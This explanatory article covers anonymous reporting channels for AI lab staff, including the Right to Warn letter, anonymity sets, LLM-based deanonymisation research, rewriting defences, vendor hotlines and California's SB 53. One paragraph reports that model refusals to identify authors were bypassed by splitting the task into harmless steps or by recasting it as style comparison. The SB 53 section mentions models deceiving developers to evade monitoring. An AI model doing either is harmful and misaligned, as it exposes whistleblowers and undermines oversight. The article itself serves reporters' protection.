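# Anonymous channels for AI lab staff to report safety violations

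## What anonymous reporting means and who it must hold against

An anonymous reporting channel lets someone inside an organisation pass on evidence of wrongdoing without giving a name. Such channels are common in companies, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the companies it covers to offer one, as Transparency International points out in *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, called on frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to provide something stronger. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, seven by name and six as "Anonymous". Four of the six worked at OpenAI at the time, and no one then working there signed by name.

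The signatories wanted AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the second, a company would "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process" for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. That wording matters because of the fourth principle, in which the signatories accepted that staff should take their concerns to an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public. A company that can claim to have such a process therefore gains a reason to object when an employee talks to a journalist.

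The signatories never define the phrase, and the letter's nine footnotes contain only quotations about AI risk from companies, governments and researchers. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, conceded in a commentary that the principles "are not fully precise" and explained them by example (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). In his good example, a concern goes anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, an official at a regulator, and a technically competent person at a government body without regulatory power. In his bad example, a phone line leads to a single board member, who can identify the employee calling and suppress anything that might embarrass the company.

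*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI's answer to the letter mentioned its Integrity Line, a 24-hour anonymous hotline that had opened about two months earlier, in April 2024. Whether such a hotline meets the request depends on how one interprets "verifiably".

### Two meanings of "verifiably anonymous"

On one reading, the reporter can check that nobody can identify them, instead of taking the operator's word for it. This is the more natural reading of the words, and it fits Saunders's remark that the principles should work without trust in the company, but it is a hard standard to meet. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff who report anonymously through the Integrity Line that the company has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". (Metadata are the records about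 a message other than its content, such as who connected to which server and when.) This may well be true, but an employee has no means of testing it. Better designs give the reporter something to inspect, such as published source code, or let them connect through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that none of them knows both sender and destination. Even then, the reporter can check only the channel, not whether a colleague remembers something that would identify them.

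The other reading concerns the recipient, who needs to check that the anonymous person works at the lab. The signatories limited their process to current and former employees, so someone must be able to tell those people from a competitor or a prankster. Their own letter, for example, gives readers no way to confirm that the six anonymous signatories ever worked at OpenAI, so readers rely on the seven who gave their names.

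An unsigned letter posted from a distant town protects its author fairly well but gives the recipient no proof that the author works at the lab. A message from a work e-mail address proves employment but identifies the sender. In *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox*, Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2026) read the European Union's whistleblowing directive as requiring both protection of the reporter's identity and a limit on who may submit a report. Their proposed system gives each entitled person a pseudonym for reporting, so the recipient knows that a report comes from someone entitled to make it. But the system also allows for "controlled identity disclosure", which means that somebody can unmask a reporter under set conditions, and the reporter has to trust whoever decides that those conditions are met. Cryptographic methods can prove membership of a group without giving anyone that power,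 though they are somewhat less convenient.

### A skipped evaluation

A lab's frontier safety framework sets out the severe harms its models might make possible, the tests it will run for them and the safeguards it will put in place before it goes further. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and noncompliance with it is the first example OpenAI gives of the AI safety concerns it invites staff to raise. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California's SB 53 now gives them some legal force.

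In an invented but realistic case, a lab's framework requires it to test how much each new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon before releasing the model. The launch date arrives before the test is ready. A manager copies the previous model's results into the launch review and marks the item complete, and the company releases the model. An engineer on the evaluation team knows that nobody ran the test.

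Suppose 2,000 people work at this lab, 40 of them can open the launch review, and eight know the test never took place. If the engineer writes only that "safety testing is inadequate", any of the 2,000 could have written it, but no recipient can act on it. A useful report has to name the model, the test and the false entry. Each of these details helps an investigator but also suggests that the author is one of the eight.

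### Anonymous and confidential reports

People often confuse confidential reporting with anonymous reporting, according to Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting*. In a confidential report, the engineer gives a name and the recipient promises not to pass it on without consent. In an anonymous report, the recipient does not know who sent it and cannot find out. A board member with caller ID can identify the caller, so Saunders's bad phone line is at best a confidential channel.

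Official definitions can be looser. NEIWA, the network of European integrity and whistleblowing authorities, counted a report as anonymous if it came with no name, telephone number, e-mail address or postal address (*Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports*, 2025). This definition is sensible for sorting incoming reports, but it ignores whether the recipient could quickly work out who wrote one, which is what an author on a team of eight most wants to know.

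When a report is confidential, the recipient can call the reporter, ask for a missing document and judge how much the reporter was in a position to see. The reporter can also show later that they made the report, which may help if they need legal protection. But the recipient then has the reporter's name on file and could be legally required to disclose it, which can't happen if the recipient never had the name. In the part of its policy that covers the European Union, for example, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, "except where disclosure is required by law".

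In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders cannot settle who is right. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, so a remedy that depends on proof does little to reassure the next person deciding whether to report. Anonymity protects people earlier, by leaving the employer unsure whom to retaliate against.

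The traditional weakness of anonymous reporting is that contact ends after the first message. A two-way mailbox largely fixes this. The reporter receives a case number and a password, and can return to an inbox where the recipient leaves questions. Of the 23 authorities that answered NEIWA's question about continued contact with anonymous reporters, 11 (48%) had a tool for it, and another six used intermediaries, pseudonyms or anonymised e-mail addresses. NEIWA found that a much higher share of anonymous reports led to an investigation where the authority had some means of writing back. Only nine authorities could supply a figure, and their powers differ, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is consistent with the authorities' most common complaint, that anonymous reports lack the information needed to follow them up.

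The mailbox has a price. Every visit creates another connection that someone might log, and every answer adds a fact about the person answering.

### The anonymity set

Engineers use the term "anonymity set" to describe more exactly how well hidden someone is. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a 2013 guide from the internet standards body IETF, defines it as a group of people whom a particular observer cannot tell apart. For a report, the set is everyone who could have sent it, given all that the observer knows.

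The size of the set of possible senders therefore depends on what the observer knows. For a journalist who knows only that the engineer's report comes from the lab, the set has 2,000 members. For someone who also knows who can open the launch review, it has 40, and for the manager who made the false entry, perhaps eight. Observers rarely forget what they learn, so in practice the set only shrinks. Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* also cautions that anonymity may be hard to keep when only a few people know the information.

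The number of people who could have written a report can also overstate how well the channel protects the reporter. If eight people are equally likely to have written it, a guess is right one time in eight. But if the manager recalls that one of them argued for postponing the launch, the manager may be 90% sure it was that person, even though all eight remain possible. The manager may also be wrong. The IETF lists misattribution, in which one person's message is attributed to another, among the harms that privacy design should prevent. In a small team, the outspoken colleague who never reported anything runs this risk.

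### Who may try to identify the reporter

The manager can try to identify the reporter without any technical access. They know who attended which meeting, who objected, who has been quiet since, and how each member of the team writes. If they see the text of the report, or even an accurate summary, they can compare it with what they already know.

A company security team knows less about the people, but on company equipment it can typically see which accounts opened the launch review and when, who downloaded or printed it, and which sites a work laptop contacted. Encryption hides the content of a web form but not the fact that someone visited the site. The IETF explains that an observer can draw conclusions from the timing, size and direction of traffic alone, or from the look-up that turns a site's name into a network address. Security staff also have a standing reason to search these records.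 OpenAI's policy counts exfiltration of internal information and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and it names Security among the teams that may lead a misconduct investigation. The company promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case and to limit access to those who need it, but one department may still end up with both a report and the logs that could reveal who wrote it.

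In October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee who is thinking of contacting an outside body should assume that the company will investigate.

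The hotline vendor relays messages between the reporter and the lab. It can hold the reporter's network address, the time of each login, the uploaded files in their original form and any contact details the reporter typed in, unless it has built its software to discard this information. Even when a lab says it cannot see the metadata, the vendor may be able to.

A court starts with no records, but it can use a subpoena, an order to hand over records or give testimony, to obtain what the other parties hold. It can then combine records that would not identify the reporter on their own. For example, the vendor's log might show an upload at 23:10 on a Tuesday, and the lab's log might show that one account copied the launch review at 22:50. Together, the logs could point to an engineer whom neither party could have identified alone. A valid order overrides a promise of secrecy unless a legal privilege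 applies, so the surest defence is never to create the record.

### Five places where identity leaks

A channel's designers can reduce the risk that devices, accounts or files will identify a reporter, but they can do far less to protect the reporter when only eight people know the reported fact, or when an investigator starts asking questions.

1. The device and the network. A work laptop may keep a record of the visit to the reporting site, and whoever runs the network can log the time of the connection even if it cannot read the message.

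2. The account. A work login, a personal e-mail address or a phone number links the report to a name, and U4, an anti-corruption research centre, warns that voice recognition can trace a hotline call.

3. Attached documents. A file may carry its author's name in hidden fields, or differ in some small way from every other employee's copy, and the lab's own logs may show who downloaded it.

4. The facts and style of the text. The engineer's report contains details that few people knew, in sentences that colleagues may recognise, and researchers have run experiments on how often software can recognise them as well.

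5. What the recipient does next. If an investigator asks for the launch review and then interviews only the evaluation team, everyone on that team learns what the report was about and roughly where it came from, even though the channel itself gave nothing away.

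## How the content of a report identifies its author

The engineer's report about the skipped evaluation can help identify them even if the channel keeps no network address, account or login time. The recipient has to read the report, and almost every useful fact in it rules out some possible authors.

### From 2,000 people to two

In the same invented case, eight of the lab's 2,000 staff know that nobody ran the test. The more detail a report contains, the fewer of them could have written it. If it describes how far the team had got with building the test, its author is one of the six who worked on the evaluation. If it recounts the meeting at which the manager decided to reuse the old results, its author is one of the two from that group who were there.

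Privacy researchers often measure anonymity in bits. When all possible authors are equally likely, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible authors, so ruling out half of them removes one bit.

| What the report gives away about its author | Possible authors | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the lab | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Has seen the launch review | 40 | 5.3 |
| Knows the test never took place | 8 | 3.0 |
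| Worked on the evaluation | 6 | 2.6 |
| Attended the meeting | 2 | 1.0 |

Citing the launch review removes slightly more than half of the engineer's initial anonymity, though few people would consider it a personal detail. Mentioning the meeting removes only 1.6 bits of anonymity, but it raises the chance that a blind guess identifies the engineer from one in six to one in two.

Encryption and Tor don't change any of these rows, because the recipient and anyone they forward the report to will read the same sentences either way.

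Bits can also measure uncertainty about the author when suspicion is uneven. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that a given person is the author. The manager who is 90% sure of one of the eight, and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other seven, has about 0.75 bits of uncertainty, which is less than in the table's last row.

Each fact in a report looks harmless by itself, so authors find it hard to judge how much anonymity they are losing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator many hours. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made it much cheaper.

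### Identifying people from what they say about their work

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had first removed some identifying details. The interviewer asked each of the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether a language model with web search could identify these scientists.

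One model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work. A second, with stronger reasoning, searched the web for publications that fitted each project and rated its confidence in each match. Its confidence was "very high" for seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. The seventh project was probably still under review, although the software had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A match to a paper with several authors only narrowed the search to a team, but some matches were to theses, which have a single author.

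Lermen and colleagues used a different method on 33 of the scientists and got 11 names. They judged nine correct and the other two wrong, because details in those two transcripts contradicted the academic profiles. No interviewee confirmed any identification, so both sets of results rest on the researchers' own judgement.

Most interviewees were not identifiable in this way. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. A web search is unlikely to identify someone who describes their job only in general terms. The scientists were exposed because they described a particular project that had a public record.

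Wen and Li then built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, and had a model write a fictional interview for each, hinting at facts from those pages without stating names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then told 15 configurations of commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to identify the speaker in each interview. Most configurations could make up to ten web searches per interview, but the researchers blocked results from the forum where they had found the people.

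The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. The models also rated their own confidence. Across the six strongest configurations, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, but 89% to 97% of the names marked high-confidence were correct. Someone using such a tool can therefore discard the less confident guesses and act on the rest, which makes the risk greater than overall accuracy suggests.

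The models' main difficulty was finding the right page. When the speaker's name appeared in a search result, they identified the speaker 91% of the time. An employer hardly has this difficulty, because it already has a list of its staff.

### Large crowds, small teams and false matches

A report's author might hope that a large organisation will hide them, and Lermen and colleagues measured how much a larger crowd helps. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tried to find each person's account among roughly 89,000. One model summarised each account, a similarity search narrowed the candidates to 100, a second model (Grok 4.1 Fast) picked one, and a third (GPT-5.2) checked the choice.

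With the threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical technique, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. With a looser threshold, at which 90% of matches were correct, the new method found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in the full pool, which was 89 times larger. The larger pool therefore protected only another 13 people in every hundred. A lab of 2,000 people is near the small end of that range.

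In a related test, an agent with open web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users from summaries of their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. If a lab used this method to find out who wrote a report, the wrong matches would be employees who had not written it.

The proportion of false matches depends on something an investigator may not know, namely whether the true author is among the candidates at all. The author of the report on the skipped test could be a contractor or someone who left last month. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

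precision = pT / (pT + pW + (1 − p)F)

Suppose, for illustration, that software tries to pick a report's author from a list of candidates. When the author is on the list, it names the right person 45% of the time and the wrong person 5% of the time. When the author isn't on the list, it still names someone 5% of the time. If the author is certain to be on the list, 90% of the names it gives are right. If there is an even chance, 82% are right, and if there is only a one in ten chance, 47% are. In that last case, a manager who has heard that the tool is "90% accurate" could be more likely to accuse the wrong person than the right one.

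A low rate of false matches in test data may not carry over to a research team, where the wrong candidates do the same work as the report's author and know many of the same facts. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate to stay low in the real world because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly there, but this argument is more convincing for the general public.

Peer review offers a closer parallel to such a team. Double-blind review hides authors' names from reviewers, but it also depends on the text not revealing who wrote it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave two open-weight models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training data ended, along with five candidate names, one of which was a real author. Without web access, the models had to rely on what they had learned about each candidate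 in training. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 68.5% of the time when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields. When the other candidates worked on similar topics, the rate was 42.3% for Qwen and 40.4% for Llama 3-70B. Llama's rate fell to 37% with a stricter method of finding similar researchers.

Similar colleagues therefore provide some cover, but the models still did about twice as well as chance, which is 20% with five candidates. They were about as good at finding a paper's least published author as its most published one, so junior researchers were not much safer than senior ones.

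Gloire and Mitra also highlight a comparison with humans. Twenty graduate researchers each judged five papers and put the real author first only 11% of the time. That is well below what random guessing would achieve, so something about the task must have misled them, and the better model's almost fourfold advantage is weak evidence that it outperforms people. The participants were also judging strangers, so the result reveals little about how well a manager could identify a report's author among eight people they have worked with for two years.

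### Writing style

All of these experiments relied mainly on what people wrote about. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, instead uses features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary to try to identify an author.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called SALA. It computes a dozen such features for a disputed text and for a suspect's known writing, then gives the figures to a language model (GPT-4.1), which judges whether the same person wrote both. The model needed these statistics to work well. When the researchers gave it only a few samples and asked it to compare the styles, it repeatedly judged that two formal news articles had different authors, and did no better than guessing.

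Researchers tested SALA on news articles, half of them by a single suspected journalist. They scored it by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is lowered by both missed authors and false accusations; guessing scores about 0.5 on this test. SALA scored 0.674 with ten samples of the suspect's writing and 0.827 with 500, with most of the improvement coming by about 300 samples. The score fell to 0.595 with three suspects and 0.363 with ten. Because F1 combines the two kinds of error, readers cannot tell from these scores how many innocent journalists the system would have accused.

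Without a list of suspects, the system did much worse. When it had to find candidates on the web, it identified nobody. When it was given a database of authors and their articles, its top three guesses included the right name 15.6% of the time. Style is therefore useful mainly to somebody who has a shortlist and a large archive of the suspects' writing. An employer can draw up the shortlist from its access records, and a few months of work e-mail could easily supply 300 samples per person.

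However, people write differently in different settings, so a whistleblower's report may not resemble the same person's e-mails. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) notes that an author's stylistic signals do not always carry over from one genre to another.

In a 2024 experiment by Bao and Carpuat on Reddit comments, software placed the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16. An engineer who answers a dozen questions from an investigator through a two-way mailbox writes a comparable amount. Rewriting each answer separately may not be enough, because the writing habits that remain in every answer can together identify the engineer, so Ma and colleagues propose choosing the rewrites together.

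### How far these results apply to a lab

None of these experiments used a whistleblower's report, and their subjects had a public trail. Lermen and colleagues studied people who had openly linked their accounts to their real names, and they acknowledge that these people are probably easier to find than users who try to stay hidden. Wen and Li also warn against reading their figures as an estimate for the general population.

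An outsider such as a journalist is therefore probably less likely to identify the engineer than the results suggest. Nobody has published a paper about the skipped evaluation, so a web search for it would find nothing. A search might still pick up incidental details, such as the engineer's previous job or an unusual speciality, but the engineer can easily leave those out.

These results may understate how easily an employer could identify a report's author. The lab can compare the report with its calendars, chat messages, code reviews and access logs, which record who did what, much as the interviews were compared with published papers. Li expects re-identification to become easier as models gain access to sources such as internal databases. If the lab has eight suspects, it also doesn't need software that can search 89,000 accounts.

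Several of the models are also out of date. Wen and Li selected a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified the speaker in 42% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra, released a little over a year later, did so in 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

A reporter cannot count on a model to refuse to identify them. Li got past the safeguards by dividing the task into steps that looked harmless. Zhang and Zhang found that models typically refused only direct requests to identify an author, and often complied when asked to compare an article's style with that of known writers. When Wen and Li added an instruction to protect privacy, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search. A lab that builds its own models can also decide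 what instructions they receive.

### Rewriting hides style better than facts

Having a language model rewrite the report protects fairly well against stylometry if the model is told which features to change. Zhang and Zhang compared an ordinary paraphrase with a guided rewrite. In the guided version, SALA lists the features that identified the author, and a model then rewrites the article to remove them. In the test with one suspect, paraphrasing lowered the score only from 0.827 to 0.762, because it tended to preserve sentence structure. Guided rewriting lowered it to 0.561, close to guessing. In the test without suspects, the share of articles with the right author in the top three fell from 15.6% to 3.5% with paraphrasing and to 1.2% with guided rewriting.

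The facts in a report can identify its author even after names are removed. Wen and Li tested how accurately 12 model configurations could identify the speakers in their 143 interviews. Average accuracy was 75.1% with no defence and 62.0% after software masked names, places and organisations. Even with this masking, 85.3% of the speakers could still be identified by at least one model. The models could do this from ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Paraphrasing the masked text reduced average accuracy to 45.9%.

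Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the models' accuracy to 34.2%, the lowest of any change to the text. A whistleblower can hardly use this method, because a false date or job title would undermine the report as soon as an investigator checked it, and might direct suspicion at a colleague. The method is also unreliable, since some models noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

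Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured how much useful content such protection removes. They took 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had matched to a person or a small group, and anonymised them in several ways. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers. The researchers measured the loss of content by counting how many of 4,758 pairs of facts a reader could still recover, each pair linking something about the interviewee to something they had said.

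| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Paired facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list of risky details drawn up for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
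| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

In AURA, the researchers' own system, a model with web search first works out which details could identify the speaker. The system then masks those passages, generates several replacements and keeps the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses the least information. AURA protected anonymity better than the earlier method and also preserved more information. But every method that left fewer than half the speakers identifiable to each of the three models also lost at least an eighth of the paired facts. The careful one-shot rewrite kept nearly all the content but left up to 33 speakers identifiable.

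The trade-off between anonymity and usefulness is worse for a whistleblower than for an interviewee. AURA kept about 97% of the facts about what people thought and did, and lost mostly facts about who they were. A social scientist can often accept that loss. But in the engineer's report, some of the facts about what happened also identify the engineer, so no rewrite can remove the identifying facts and leave a report that somebody can act on.

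### Choosing which details to leave out

The details that do most to identify a report's author are not always the ones most useful to an investigator. In the invented case, the investigator needs the launch review to compare its figures with those of the previous model and see that they are identical. The investigator does not need to know about the meeting, at least at first. If the engineer leaves out the meeting and the team's progress on the test, the number of possible authors stays at eight instead of falling to two, and the investigator loses almost nothing.

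A report should generally point to evidence that many people could have seen and say little about how its author came to see it. Roles and exact dates often reveal this. "The biosecurity results in the launch review match the previous model's" is safer than "when I raised this on Tuesday, my manager told me to copy them across", and easier to check. But only the second sentence contains evidence of intent. If the manager later claims it was an innocent mistake, the investigator will want to know about that conversation, and the author will have to decide again how much to reveal.

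Also leaving out the model and the test would restore nearly all of the original 11 bits, but the investigator would then have to search the whole company. An investigator who has to ask around to find out what a report is about will also alert more people to its existence.

Structured forms can make it harder to identify a reporter by writing style, because short answers and tick boxes contain few sentences to analyse. Whether the facts in a form identify the reporter depends on the questions. A question about which record is false helps the investigator. Questions about how the reporter learned of the problem, or what their job is, collect information the reporter should withhold, so they ought to be optional and come with an explanation of the risk. A form with only yes-or-no questions would allow garbling, the addition of random false positives to the answers, but investigators couldn't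 use it to work out which launch review to open.

Waiting can enlarge the anonymity set if knowledge of the problem spreads in the meantime. Suppose a month after the launch another team tries to build on the missing test, and 20 more people find out that it never happened. The eight possible authors become 28, a gain of 1.8 bits. Delay also weakens the connection between opening a file and sending a report. Cover traffic (dummy messages that disguise real ones) cannot do this if the report itself reveals when its author saw the file. But people may also leave the company while the engineer waits, and the old access logs may still exist. More fundamentally, waiting in this case means the public keeps using a model that nobody tested.

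### Where to write the draft

A person who wants a language model to disguise their report has to show it the original first. For staff at an AI lab, the worst choice is their employer's own model, though it is likely to be excellent and easy to access. If the company keeps records of prompts, they will link the engineer's account name to a draft that reveals more than the version eventually sent. A security team that receives the report could search those records for the name of an evaluation it mentions. Using an outside chatbot leaves the record with another company, which a court could order to hand it over.

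Running an open-weight model on a personal computer avoids both problems, and AURA's results suggest that smaller models can be good enough. Li and colleagues found that two versions of Qwen3.5, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, protected speakers about as well as GPT-4.1 and preserved slightly more of the content. But the best-performing setups relied on a separate online model with web search, which had to read the original text to list the risky details. With a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation, the two Qwen models left three to 12 of the 53 speakers identifiable, compared with zero to seven with the online model's list.

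The fixed list would also miss the details that matter most in a lab, such as who attended a meeting, because it covers only attributes like occupation. A model outside the company would lack the information that only two people on the evaluation team were in the room. The engineer knows this and can check how many colleagues could have written each sentence of the draft.

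## Company hotlines and California's requirement for an anonymous channel

At most large companies, the standard way to report anonymously is through a hotline that an outside vendor runs for the employer. The vendor passes the contents of the report to the company but withholds, or never records, the technical details that would show who sent it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous way to report internally, and a vendor's hotline is probably the easiest way to comply.

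### How a report travels through a hotline

Vendors differ in the details, but the engineer usually starts by opening a web form that carries the lab's name and is hosted by the vendor. The form asks what happened, when and where, who was involved, and often how the reporter found out. It accepts attachments and lets reporters choose whether to give their name. Reporters who phone instead speak to one of the vendor's operators, who asks much the same questions and types up the answers.

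A web form delivers the engineer's sentences word for word, so the lab can compare them with employees' e-mails to try to identify the writer. A phone operator's notes hide the caller's writing style, but the operator hears the caller's voice and the vendor's telephone system may receive the caller's number. OpenAI's Integrity Line takes both spoken and written reports.

The reporter then gets a case number and a password, which open the two-way mailbox. An anonymous reporter who loses them usually has to start again, because the vendor has no e-mail address to send a reset link to. Reporters also need to store them carefully, because anyone who finds the case number in a reporter's work notes and can match it to the report will know who wrote it.

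The vendor's next steps depend on which services the company has bought. Its staff or software may translate the report, flag an immediate threat to someone's life, or strip hidden author names from attached files. The system may also redirect a report that accuses one of its usual recipients. Some vendors forward web reports without anyone reading them. Filtering can remove names but seldom removes identifying facts, because even an attentive operator is unlikely to realise that only two people could have written a sentence about a particular meeting.

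The company's own staff then read the report in a case-management system. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, and the company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. If Compliance wants to know which launch review contains the false entry, it leaves a question in the mailbox and waits for the engineer to check it. OpenAI may also ask an anonymous reporter to meet its staff. The reporter can decline, and agreeing would make the report confidential rather than anonymous.

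### What the vendor can log and what the lab can ask for

A web server needs a visitor's network address to send back a page, but its operator decides whether to keep the address afterwards. For phone reports, the vendor could also keep the caller's number and a recording. Hotline vendors commonly promise not to store network addresses or caller numbers, but the hosting company, the security software in front of the website and the telephone carrier may still produce their own logs.

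OpenAI says it has no way to access the metadata, but it does not disclose in its policy what the vendor logs or for how long. The vendor may never record a reporter's network address, or it may keep addresses for a few weeks to defend the site against attacks, without showing them to its customers. OpenAI's statement would be true in either case, but a court could demand the addresses only if the vendor had kept them.

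The contract between lab and vendor determines what the lab may request from the vendor, and companies rarely publish such contracts. European data-protection law gives some idea of the relationship. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller", and a hotline vendor would normally be its "processor", which must follow the controller's documented instructions. When the contract ends, the processor returns or deletes the data, as the controller chooses. A lab could therefore argue that it was entitled to request any connection logs its vendor had kept, unless the contract ruled this out. The EU's whistleblowing rules would limit what the lab could do with the logs, but California's new statute contains no comparable limit.

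The vendor has a commercial reason to protect reporters, since few people would use a hotline known for exposing them. But its customer is the employer, and the reporter is not a party to their contract. If the vendor and the employer disagree about whether to reveal something, the reporter may never hear about it.

A lab could make its promise more credible by publishing contract clauses in which the vendor agrees to keep no IP addresses, the lab gives up any right to request identifying data, and an outside auditor is assigned to check both. The vendor could also promise to leave a warning in the mailbox if anyone demanded the data, where the law allows it. The engineer would still have to trust other people, but more of them would have something to lose by breaking their word. For now, the engineer can control only their own end of the connection, by using a personal device away from the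 office network and, if the vendor's website accepts it, Tor. The same advice applies to the EU's tool for reporting AI companies, which also runs on a vendor's platform.

### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires only "large frontier developers" to provide an anonymous channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the institute, a legal think tank, counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI as the only large one. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, and training runs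 have grown since, so the law probably covers more companies now.

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a "covered employee" can disclose information anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The developer must send the person who made the disclosure a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

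Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

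The engineer with the skipped evaluation would not have to show any of this. The Act requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI lists failure to comply with that framework among the violations staff can report. The engineer can report that the lab committed to a test and didn't run it. This is also better for anonymity. Anyone who could read the launch review might notice that its figures match the previous model's, but perhaps only the evaluation team knows enough to argue that the untested model could help kill more than 50 people.

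The institute criticises the law for not explaining what makes a process "reasonable", and worries that a lab could put the channel under its in-house lawyers, or under an executive whom a report might accuse. The Labor Code's definitions do not cover "anonymously" either, so a form that asks for no name might satisfy the statute even if the vendor kept every visitor's network address. The institute also notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to find out who sent a report.

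Staff can instead report to California's Attorney General through the hotline mentioned in section 1107.1. The institute notes that neither this hotline nor the state's emergency-services office, which handles reports of safety incidents, has to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality. But the Act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A lab therefore should not be able to obtain these reports with a records request.

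### Who may use the channel

A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as such an incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to injury, death or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
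- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that this definition might be read broadly to cover anyone at a lab who works on information security, because they help keep the model weights safe. It might also be read narrowly to cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute expects that courts may have to decide which reading applies.

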